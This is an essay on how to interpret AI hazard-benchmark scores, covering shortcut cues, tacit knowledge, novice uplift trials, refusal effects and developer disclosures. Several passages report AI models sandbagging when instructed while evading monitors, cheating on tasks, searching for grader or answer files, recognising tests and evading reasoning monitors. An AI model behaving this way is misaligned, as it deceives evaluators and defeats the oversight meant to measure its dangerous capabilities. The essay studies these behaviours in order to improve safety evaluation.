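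A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI notes that it is difficult to tell from a model's actions alone whether a poor result was intentional or reflected a lack of ability. The trace could settle the question if the intention appeared in it. But when OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so without alerting monitors designed to detect sandbagging. This isn't evidence that Astra sandbags unprompted, but it does mean that a trace with nothing suspicious in it no longer rules out sandbagging.

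The pattern of answers gives some independent evidence. On WMDP's 408 chemistry questions, a blind guesser would rarely score below 21 percent. A model that scored 15 percent would probably be recognising some of the right answers and avoiding them, unless the scoring program was misreading its replies or a cue was steering it towards wrong answers. An evaluator should also be suspicious if a model misses questions that weaker models find easy while answering harder ones correctly, or if it does much worse than its predecessor. A model that lowered its score moderately and mostly missed hard questions would pass all of these checks.

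METR is somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating, because OpenAI detected and reported the model's misbehaviour. METR would be more concerned about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says ruling this out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which outside testers do not get in a conventional pre-release evaluation.

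## Testing whether the knowledge can be used

A model can answer a question correctly without using a shortcut and still be of little help to someone doing the work. Usable know-how is knowledge that a model, or a person it helps, can apply to complete a practical task. This takes more than facts, as Li and colleagues conceded in their caveat about high WMDP scores. The model or person must also select the relevant facts, put them in order, adapt them to the conditions and change course when something fails. The writer of a test question has usually selected the relevant facts already.

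Mayonnaise is a convenient harmless example because the recipe is short and often fails. The cook whisks oil into egg yolk and lemon juice, which breaks the oil into tiny droplets, and substances in the yolk keep the droplets from merging. A model with this knowledge can help a cook only if it can also explain that the first oil must go in drop by drop while the rest can go in faster, adjust the method for a blender, and work out why a batch turned into greasy liquid.

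### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge, a term from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is knowledge that people use but can't easily put into words. In biology, according to Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and sense memory that people acquire through hands-on mentorship.

Knowledge that people can learn only by doing the work themselves is called somatic tacit knowledge. For example, a practised cook feels the whisk drag as mayonnaise thickens and adds the oil more slowly before the mayonnaise splits. A written answer can't show whether the test-taker has this skill.

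Other tacit knowledge could be written down but seldom is. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, describes the small decisions and troubleshooting steps that never reach the methods section of a paper. In a kitchen, a cook might stand a bowl on a damp cloth to keep it still while both hands are busy. Once someone posts that tip online, a model can learn it. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. An evaluator who claims that a task "requires tacit knowledge" should therefore specify whether that means unwritten tips or manual skill, because a text-based test can measure only knowledge of the tips.

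### Five grades of evidence

An evaluator can look for usable know-how in five ways, ordered from weaker to stronger evidence. All five can start from the same invented question. A cook whisks oil, drop by drop, into one egg yolk and a teaspoon of lemon juice. The mayonnaise becomes very thick, then splits as the cook keeps adding oil. What would have prevented this?

- A. A spoonful of water
- B. A pinch of sugar
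- C. A larger bowl
- D. Slower pouring

The answer is A. The droplets need some watery liquid between them, and one yolk with a teaspoon of juice doesn't hold enough for that much oil.

The simplest check is to ask the model why each distractor is wrong. A good reply on option D would explain that slow pouring matters, but that this cook was already adding the oil drop by drop. A model that chose A because of a cue may miss this. The evidence is weak, though, because models can write a plausible justification for a choice they made on other grounds, as the experiments with planted hints showed.

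Changing the conditions gives better evidence, because the model can't succeed by giving the same answer every time. In one new version, the cook adds half the oil at the start and the mixture splits at once, so the answer becomes D. In another, the cook uses a steel bowl instead of a glass one, and the answer should stay A. A model that always answers A will fail the first, and a model that changes its answer whenever the text changes will fail the second. The evaluator should give credit only when the model gets the whole set right.

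The steps of a practical task also depend on one another. The evaluator could ask the model to plan mayonnaise for 40 people, then question it about the quantities, the order of work, when to add water and how to store the mayonnaise. Each answer may look sensible alone even if the plan fails, for instance because the model doubles the oil in one step but leaves the water unchanged in another. The evaluator could also say partway through that the cook has only half the lemon juice needed, and check whether the later steps make up for the missing liquid.

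Small error rates matter more in such a chain. If a task has 20 steps and the advice on each is right 95 percent of the time, independently, the whole task goes right only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). If the model and the person it is helping notice and fix four out of five mistakes, each step goes right 99 percent of the time and the whole task succeeds 82 percent of the time. Accuracy on single-step questions would be 95 percent in both cases.

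Recovering from mistakes takes diagnosis, and an unfamiliar failure tests this best because the model can't recite the standard causes. Suppose a batch of mayonnaise stayed stable all evening, then separated overnight at the back of a very cold fridge. The usual causes, pouring the oil too fast and using too little water, don't explain why it separated only after several hours. A strong answer would suggest that the cold partly solidified the oil and that the crystals broke the films around the droplets. It would also propose a check, such as keeping half of the next batch on a warmer shelf. The evaluator can withhold details, such as the fridge's temperature, until the model asks for them.

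The troubleshooting tests discussed earlier come close to this, but they describe the failure in words, so an expert has already chosen which details to mention. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces BioBasicsBench, which leaves more of that choice to the model. It has 100 routine tasks in which an agent interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because everyday lab work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests based on charts from published papers may miss.

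The strongest evidence that a model's knowledge can be used is a novice succeeding at the task with the model's help. An evaluator could recruit 80 people who have never made mayonnaise, give half of them the internet and the other half the internet plus the model, and have a judge who doesn't know who was in which group inspect the results. The internet-only group is essential because many beginners would succeed with just a video. This design also tests what the person contributes, such as asking the right question, spotting bad advice and doing the physical work.

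A model's success at the earlier grades still counts if it fails at this last one. A beginner may fail with advice that would have been enough for a trained cook, so a trial with novices gives little evidence of what the model could do for an expert.

### Epoch AI's critique of biology tests

Developers have relied heavily on tests that involve no novices or laboratory work. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the published biology evaluations of eight AI companies. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's.

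Ho and Berg's clearest example of an artificial test is ProtocolQA, in which models must find an error inserted into a published laboratory protocol. It is unclear how well such errors match the ones people make in practice, or what the test measures, since an attacker could consult the correct protocol. Similarly, a cook could use any cookbook to catch a mayonnaise recipe that calls for salt instead of oil, but most real failures happen to people who are following a correct recipe.

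They consider the Virology Capabilities Test substantially more informative because its writers aimed at practical problems and tacit knowledge. They think WMDP's questions often resemble a science quiz.

Ho and Berg also address two objections from people who doubt that language models add much to the risk of biological weapons. The first is that the work needs somatic tacit knowledge, which text-based tests can't measure. Ho and Berg think this objection may be overstated, since expert virologists don't seem to treat manual skill as much more important than other obstacles. The second is that the work needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. They note that many people already have access to laboratories.

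Text-based trials with people can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 compared plans for acquiring a biological weapon written by people with and without access to the model. The threshold for significant additional risk was five times the score of the internet-only group, which was 25 percent. Ho and Berg ask whether this would require a score of 125 percent. If 100 percent is the maximum, no model could raise the score more than fourfold, however dangerous it was. Anthropic's model card doesn't give the range of possible scores, so readers can't tell whether the threshold could be reached.

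The reply to much of this criticism is that an imperfect test can still help rule out danger. Ho and Berg themselves, like Li and colleagues, trust low scores more than high ones. If a model that is really trying can't find a planted error in a routine protocol, it probably can't diagnose a subtler one in a real experiment. This argument becomes less useful with each generation of models, because a test that every leading model passes can't rule out danger in any of them. By mid-2025, most public biology question sets had already reached that point.

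Ho and Berg conclude that existing tests are not strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that the danger is plausible. They therefore think Anthropic was largely justified in adding stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. They argue that settling the matter probably requires trials in real laboratories. But a trial may overstate a model's help if the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would have to obtain, or understate it if the participants have too little time or motivation.

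### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial, which began in the same month that Ho and Berg published their critique. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to have access to either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

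Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The organisers gave them goals but no protocols. Their only training was in safety and, before the random assignment, four hours on using language models. The five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each person was in.

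| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |

The main result is too imprecise to conclude much from. If two more people in the group with models had finished, that group would have led by 7.8 percent to 6.6 percent. The improvement in growing cells is more convincing, and participants with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average. But that improvement reaches conventional statistical significance only if the analysis leaves out people who dropped out or missed sessions, and it is one of several comparisons.

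Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pools evidence across all five tasks. For a typical task of this kind, they estimate that access to AI models multiplies a novice's chance of success by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 30 percent of novices can do a task with the internet alone, the central estimate means about 43 percent could do it with the internet and AI models. The interval allows for anything from a drop to 22 percent to a rise to 79 percent. They put the probability of any gain at 85.5 percent. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one, but it suggests that the average gain from mid-2025 models was not very large.

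Counting only finished tasks misses some of the help participants received. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models helped people start tasks and get further, but participants still rarely finished within eight weeks.

The trial also provides some evidence about tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show technique that text can't. Yet more than half of the internet-only group grew cells, which experts had expected to be difficult because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge cell health from a mentor. Some manual skills may therefore be easier to learn alone than the skeptics assume.

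An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), used a similar design with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Some had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the others had only the internet. The pilot was too small to yield a statistically significant result, so it was mainly useful for observing how people worked with the model.

### What the trial can say about later models

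Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the group with models would complete the core tasks. Far fewer people succeeded, and at the observed rates the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Even the models in the trial could therefore have helped considerably, although it found no significant difference.

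Whether the result applies to later models depends on why the novices failed. A more accurate model could help a good deal if the novices were given wrong advice, but it would change little if they lacked manual skill. To find out, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND.

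Rodriguez and colleagues focused on choosing the right materials and method for one of the core tasks, a step people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis recorded that 56 participants with models had requested the correct materials and that 12 of them (21 percent) succeeded. This made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested incorrect materials along with the correct ones, and then used the incorrect ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people whose last attempt used materials and a method that could have worked. With the same 12 successes, the success rate for the hands-on work rises to 41 percent.

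This is good evidence that bad advice was part of the problem, though 41 percent may be too high for novices in general. The people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful or able than the others. If so, giving the right materials to everyone else would produce a lower success rate. Rodriguez and colleagues partly allow for this when they note that the others might have failed at the bench anyway.

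They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts and handle badly written prompts better. This suggests that a new trial could find a larger benefit, but it doesn't show how large, because better answers to old prompts are evidence only about the model. A novice would still have to follow the advice correctly.

A real project also differs from the trial in ways that could make it easier or harder. Newer models may have specialised biology tools, and people are becoming more practised at using models. Participants often used the models lightly (40 percent never uploaded an image), although those who used them more did no better at growing cells. On the other hand, the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which made the trial easier than a real project. Hong and colleagues warn that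 their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published yet, and the other evidence is indirect. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, September 2026) reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the lab. The study covered trained scientists, who already have the manual skills that novices lack and may gain less from basic instruction.

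Forecasts don't fill the gap either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to be twice as high if a future repeat of the trial showed a fivefold gain. This gives some idea of how large a result would alarm them, but they predicted the original trial poorly, expecting 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the group with models to complete the core tasks.

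### Novices with models on a computer

Trials on a computer leave out hands-on lab work, but they are cheaper and can cover more tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. The models, which included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were of about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

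They report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for each wrong one. The novices' accuracy was about 5 percent without models and over 17 percent with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 percent with models and 5.1 percent without, while experts using the internet scored 22.2 percent.

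The gain looks much larger than the laboratory trial's 1.4-fold estimate. If the internet-only accuracy is 5 percent, Zhang and colleagues' interval corresponds to accuracy 2.4 to 5.3 times as high, which barely overlaps with the laboratory trial's range of 0.74 to 2.62. The tasks and participants differed, so the hands-on work may not account for the whole gap. Still, the comparison suggests that helping a novice answer questions about an experiment is easier than helping them carry it out.

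The number of participants is another reason for caution. Ten people without a science background did the question sets, alternating between working with and without models. Ten people are a narrow basis for claims about novices in general, even if they answer many questions. Another 47 people, with a science or engineering background and programming experience, did the longer tasks, usually one each.

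Novices often did worse than the models they were using. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the models alone scored 49.2 percent, while novices who could consult models scored 25.3 percent. A model's own score can therefore be a poor estimate of what its users will achieve. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, assisted novices did better than the best model alone, scoring 27.8 percent to its 21.1 percent. That result is less reliable because a few participants found some of the questions online.

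Assisted novices were also overconfident. When they reported complete confidence, they scored about 45 percent on average, compared with roughly 35 percent for equally confident novices without models. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad will still take many wrong steps in a laboratory, where each mistake can set the work back by days.

### Answering from a source passage

Most hazard benchmarks test what a model remembers, but a user can give the model the relevant document. O'Brien and colleagues examined how much this matters, using the models they had trained without text about hazardous biology. They produced 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. They meant each question to be one that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They tested the models twice, "closed-book"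 with only the question and "open-book" with a passage that contained the answer.

The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well on the open-book version. A model with a low closed-book score may therefore still be able to answer when it has a document or a search tool, so judging its capability by recall alone could underestimate it.

A model's success with the passage doesn't show that it has usable know-how. The questions are designed so that a non-expert could find the answers in the abstract, so the test mainly measures reading comprehension. O'Brien and colleagues point out that where a model can search for hazardous information, a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model would offer limited uplift. This argument is strongest for a single clear passage. A model might add more when the information is scattered across many technical papers, which this test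 doesn't cover.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried Circuit-Breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. Filtered models with this extra training were less able to answer correctly even when the passage contained the answer. An evaluator therefore has to test separately whether a model knows a fact and whether it can use that fact when a passage supplies it.

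The evaluator can ask the same questions with no passage, with an accurate passage, and with a deliberately altered one. For the mayonnaise question, the altered passage might replace water with an invented powder as the ingredient that keeps a thick mixture from splitting. A model that answers with the powder is using the passage, while one that still answers with water is relying on memory or has detected the error. To make the test more like real work, the evaluator can supply ten documents, only two of them relevant, and ask for a plan that combines those two.

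To measure uplift, a trial should also compare people who have the source with people who have both the source and the model. One task in Zhang and colleagues' study, a demanding design exercise called Long-Form Virology, came close to this by giving all the novices the key research paper. Those without models scored 58.2 percent and those with models 53.4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models had less to contribute because the novices could read the paper instead of searching for information. However, some models refused to help, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions. They also didn't give the models the paper, so a fairer trial would give it to both the novice and the model.

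## Judging a score from all the tests together

An evaluator who has run several of these checks on a model has to combine the results into a single judgement. For example, the evaluator might run a hypothetical hazard benchmark of 400 four-option questions once normally and once with the questions hidden, then compare the two runs question by question.

| | Right from the options alone | Wrong from the options alone | Total |
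|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the question shown | 170 | 130 | 300 |
| Wrong with the question shown | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 190 | 210 | 400 |

The model's full accuracy is 300/400, or 75 percent, and its choices-only accuracy is 190/400, or 47.5 percent. If the evaluator drops the 190 questions that the model answered correctly from the options alone, the model's accuracy on the other 210 is 130/210, or 61.9 percent.

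### Why neither 75 nor 61.9 percent is the level of knowledge

The 75 percent includes lucky guesses. If the model guessed at random whenever it lacked the knowledge to answer, it answered about 67 percent of the questions from knowledge. If cues in the options improved its guesses, that share would be lower.

The 61.9 percent score has errors in both directions as a measure of what the model knows. It includes lucky guesses, and the usual correction for guessing implies that the model knows only about 49 percent of the 210 answers. It also leaves out questions that the model may well have known. A choices-only accuracy of 47.5 percent is what we would expect if the model could work out 120 answers from the options alone and guessed on the other 280, getting 70 right by luck. More than a third of the 190 dropped questions would then have nothing wrong with them. Luck also explains the 20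 questions that the model got right only when it couldn't see the question. If the model, when shown the question, did no better on the 70 lucky questions than on the 210, it would miss about 27 of the 70.

On the 280 questions that the options did not give away, the model knows about 49 percent of the answers, or 138. It may know all or none of the answers to the other 120, since either knowledge or cues would lead it to the right option. As a rough estimate, it therefore knows between 138 and 258 of the 400 answers, or 34 to 64 percent. Both ends of this range should be lower if the model also used cues that work only when the question is visible, and higher if it held back answers it knew.

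### Adding the other checks

The evaluator now adds three results. The model scores 71 percent on reworded questions and 48 percent when it must answer without options. Experts code the traces of 50 randomly chosen correct answers and find that the model took the intended route in 40.

The four-point fall after rewording suggests that the model doesn't depend much on the exact wording. The evaluator can't attribute even those four points to memory without also rewording some new questions. A model that remembered the words of the right answers would also pass this check.

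The free-answer score is the best single estimate of what the model could tell a user. Its 95 percent interval is about 43 to 53 percent. The score may slightly underestimate the model's knowledge, because a model can recognise some answers it can't produce, and the grader may reject some good replies.

The traces suggest a higher figure. If 80 percent of the 300 correct answers followed the intended route, that makes 240 answers, or 60 percent of the test. Fifty traces are a small sample, so the true figure could be between about 50 and 67 percent.

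The model gave only 192 correct free answers. If both estimates are right, there are at least 48 questions on which it wrote sound reasoning when it could see the options but couldn't give the answer without them. Experts can code more traces from these questions to find out why. In some cases the model will have recognised an answer that it couldn't recall, and in others it will have followed a cue and written a plausible reason for its choice.

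Judging from all the tests, the model can probably state the answers to about half of the questions and recognise the answers to perhaps 60 percent. Its score of 75 percent measures only how well it does at multiple choice.

### Which checks share a weakness

Agreement among several results is convincing only if no single fault could have distorted them all. The table shows how four common faults would affect each result.

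| Result | Cues in the options | Memory of the items | Wrong answer keys | Model holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test, 75% | Too high | Too high | Too low | Too low |
| Reworded test, 71% | Too high | Somewhat too high | Too low | Too low |
| Questions not given away, 61.9% | Somewhat too high | Somewhat too high | Too low | Too low |
| Free answers, 48% | No effect | Too high | Too low | Too low |
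| Intended route, 80% of correct answers | Too high if traces omit the cue | Too high if traces omit the memory | Little effect | Little effect |

The full and reworded scores are close, but the model saw the same options in both runs, so their agreement isn't evidence that it answered without relying on cues in the options. The 61.9 percent reuses the answers behind the 75 percent, so it isn't a separate measurement.

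The free answers and the traces are more independent of each other, because cues in the options can't raise the free-answer score and a harsh grader can't change what experts find in the traces. Both give estimates of the model's knowledge well below 75 percent, which is the main support for the verdict.

None of these checks would reveal that a model was holding back, and memorized questions could affect the results of all of them. The evaluator needs other evidence on both problems, such as results from a version of the model that doesn't refuse and from new questions by different writers.

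### Ruling danger in and ruling it out

Shortcuts inflate scores, so they weaken the claim that a high-scoring model has dangerous knowledge. They do much less to weaken the claim that a low-scoring model lacks it, because a model that scores low even with shortcuts must know less than its score suggests.

Refusals, wrong answer keys and deliberate underperformance lower a model's score below what its knowledge would earn. A model that scores high despite refusing some questions probably knows more than its score indicates, which strengthens the case that it is dangerous. A low score from a model that refuses questions is poor evidence that it is safe.

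Suppose the developer of the invented model has decided that the model would be dangerous if it knew more than a certain share of the answers. The conclusion the evidence supports depends on what that share is.

| Threshold | Is the model above it? | Is the model below it? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Probably, unless it memorised the items | Not supported |
| 55% | Not established | Not established |
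| 80% | Not supported | Probably, if it tried its best and the keys are sound |

The conditions at the 80 percent threshold can easily fail. If the model knew the answers to 12 questions that it refused, and 10 other answers marked wrong were right, it should have scored 322 out of 400, or 80.5 percent. Evaluators should therefore spend money on checking the answer keys and testing a version of the model that refuses less if they want to rule danger out, and on free-response answers and new questions if they want to show that a model is dangerous.

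Two versions of one OpenAI model show how much refusals can lower a score. GPT-Rosalind-6, offered only to approved life-science organisations, has the same weights (trained parameters) as GPT-6 Astra but refuses less. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives their results on a test of biological risk knowledge. Astra refused 29.2 percent of the questions and scored 63.3 percent, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 percent and scored 78.3 percent. Astra's score therefore understated its knowledge by at least 15 points.

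OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct. For GPT-Rosalind-6 this is 85.0 percent, which is above the 80 percent that OpenAI treats as an indicator of "High" biological capability. Assuming the worst is sensible when the aim is to rule out danger, but it doesn't establish that the model has the knowledge. To reach 80 percent, the model would have to correctly answer about a quarter of the questions it refused.

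Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to allow for. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and is better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the model's results on the biology tests for the High level fell slightly, and worries about sandbagging. Many other things could explain a slight fall, and OpenAI classed the model as High anyway. The possibility of sandbagging would matter much more if a developer used such a fall to justify weaker safeguards.

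### Kane's argument-based approach

The four-step procedure that Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt to benchmarks follows the argument-based approach of the psychometrician Michael Kane. In the first half, the evaluator lists the inferences that lead from the score to the conclusion and the assumptions each one needs. Kane calls this the interpretation or use argument. In the second half, the validity argument, the evaluator weighs the evidence for those assumptions. Kane compared the inferences to the spans of a bridge, because one failed inference can undermine the conclusion even if the others hold.

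Suppose someone claims that the invented model can give a user roughly half of the information the benchmark covers, and that its developer should therefore restrict access to it.

| Step | Assumption | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| From replies to a score | The keys are right, the software reads the replies correctly and the model tries | None yet | Untested |
| From these questions to similar ones | The questions are a fair sample and the model hasn't seen them | 400 questions; 71% after rewording | Plausible, but needs new questions |
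| From multiple choice to free answers | The model does as well without options | 48% | Fails for 75%, holds for about half |
| From answers to knowledge | The model uses the intended process | 47.5% from the options alone; 40 of 50 traces | Partly supported |
| From knowledge to a decision | Restricting access does more good than harm | None from the benchmark | Needs its own argument |

The last four rows follow the steps that Freiesleben and Zezulka call generalization, extrapolation, conceptualization and decision. The first row is an addition covering the faults most likely to make a hazard score too low. It matters less for this claim, since correcting those faults would mostly raise the score, but it is the weakest step in the argument for the opposite claim, that the model knows too little to be dangerous.

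Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that a sound interpretation of a score isn't enough to justify acting on it. Following Kane, they ask that a decision rule reflect the costs and benefits of acting, treat different groups fairly and have no harmful wider effects. A fixed threshold could fail the last condition by giving developers a reason to train models to refuse the test's questions.

The costs determine how sure an evaluator has to be. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, M the cost of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, and N the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Assuming the safeguards work, they are worth having if

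p × M > (1 − p) × N, or p > N / (M + N).

If missing a danger is nine times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, the developer should add safeguards once p exceeds 10 percent. A developer can therefore be right to act without showing that a model is dangerous. For example, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model gave significant help with weapons.

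Claiming that one model is more capable than another often requires weaker assumptions than claiming that a model falls above or below a threshold. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. When researchers rebuilt it with new images, models did about 11 to 14 percent worse but ranked in the same order.

### What developers disclose

Reflection makes a comparative claim of this kind in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, where it rates Beam's chemical weapons risk "Limited", meaning that Beam adds no material risk beyond comparable open models. Part of the evidence is that Beam scored 62.4 percent on WMDP's chemistry questions, while the highest scorer, GLM-5.3, scored 78.2 percent. Cues that helped every model equally would not invalidate this comparison, but models differ in how much they gain from seeing the answer options.

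Reflection says its software scored the chemistry test by taking whichever of the letters A to D had the highest probability as the model's answer. Like cloze scoring, this method prevents the model from refusing, but it also prevents it from writing out its reasoning, so there are no traces to read. Reflection, like xAI, reports no choices-only score for the test.

Reflection discloses more about how Beam reached its results in the agent tests. It read traces from two biology tasks and found that Beam had searched for files whose names suggested graders or expected answers. None of the searches found anything that helped. On one of the tasks, Beam succeeded in 23 of 28 attempts, or 82.1 percent, after Reflection excluded two that ran out of time. Counting those two as failures would give 76.7 percent. Reflection published the counts, so readers can calculate the rate either way.

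Reflection draws a stronger conclusion from a trial with novices than the evidence supports. Ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3 to write a laboratory plan, and 17 of the 20 scored zero. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, though it acknowledges that the result isn't statistically significant. No group worked without a model, so the trial could compare the two models but couldn't measure the uplift from either.

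OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) connects tests to decisions by separating the biology evaluations for the High threshold from those for the Critical threshold. It lists others as additional information. In Bio-Probe, one of OpenAI's exploratory tests, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The 21 experimental results come from academics who have not yet published them, according to OpenAI's description, quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Using unpublished results is a strong safeguard against memorised answers, though 21 is a small number.

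OpenAI also corrected GPT-6 Astra's published score on World-Class Biology, because Astra had been able to search the web and the models it was compared with had not. Astra's card first gave 61.6 percent. According to Infobae, the corrected figure is 59.2 percent.

Outside testers add detail about which version of a model produced a result. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several variants of the same model, including one with no biological safeguards. An early variant with its external filters turned off rarely refused one hazardous task. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every time. A refusal rate reported without the variant and date could therefore mislead readers about the released model.

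The same problem affects Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable blocks a biology request, an older model, Opus 5, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A biology benchmark run on Fable could therefore be partly scoring Opus 5. Anthropic also reports that both versions were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected they were being tested, which makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

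*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes evidence from Anthropic's card for these models about how Mythos 5.2 falls short. Expert teams used the model on demanding research exercises. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's next biology threshold. Thezvi agrees but asks what result would have crossed it.

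That question may become harder to answer. According to *Section 2* of the online guide to the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic's 2026 policy places less emphasis on thresholds that rule a capability in or out and more on overall assessments of risk. Overall assessments suit cases where no single score is decisive, but readers can check one only if the developer states what would have changed it.

Most of these disclosures help readers judge whether a score is too low, which is the more urgent question when a developer claims a model is safe. Checks for inflated scores are also practical to publish, as Anthropic showed when it reported how Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, the web-search test, changed after the company removed leaked answers.

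A report on a hazard benchmark should publish:

- the claim it makes, the threshold, and the result that would have led to a different decision
- the exact version tested, with its safeguards, tools and prompt, and whether another model answers blocked requests
- the four counts from comparing the full and choices-only runs
- the score with refusals counted as wrong, counted as right and left out
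- the free-answer score, with the grader's error rates
- the effect of rewording on the benchmark and on new questions
- the share of correct answers that experts traced to the intended route, with the sample size and their agreement
- the number of answer keys that experts dispute
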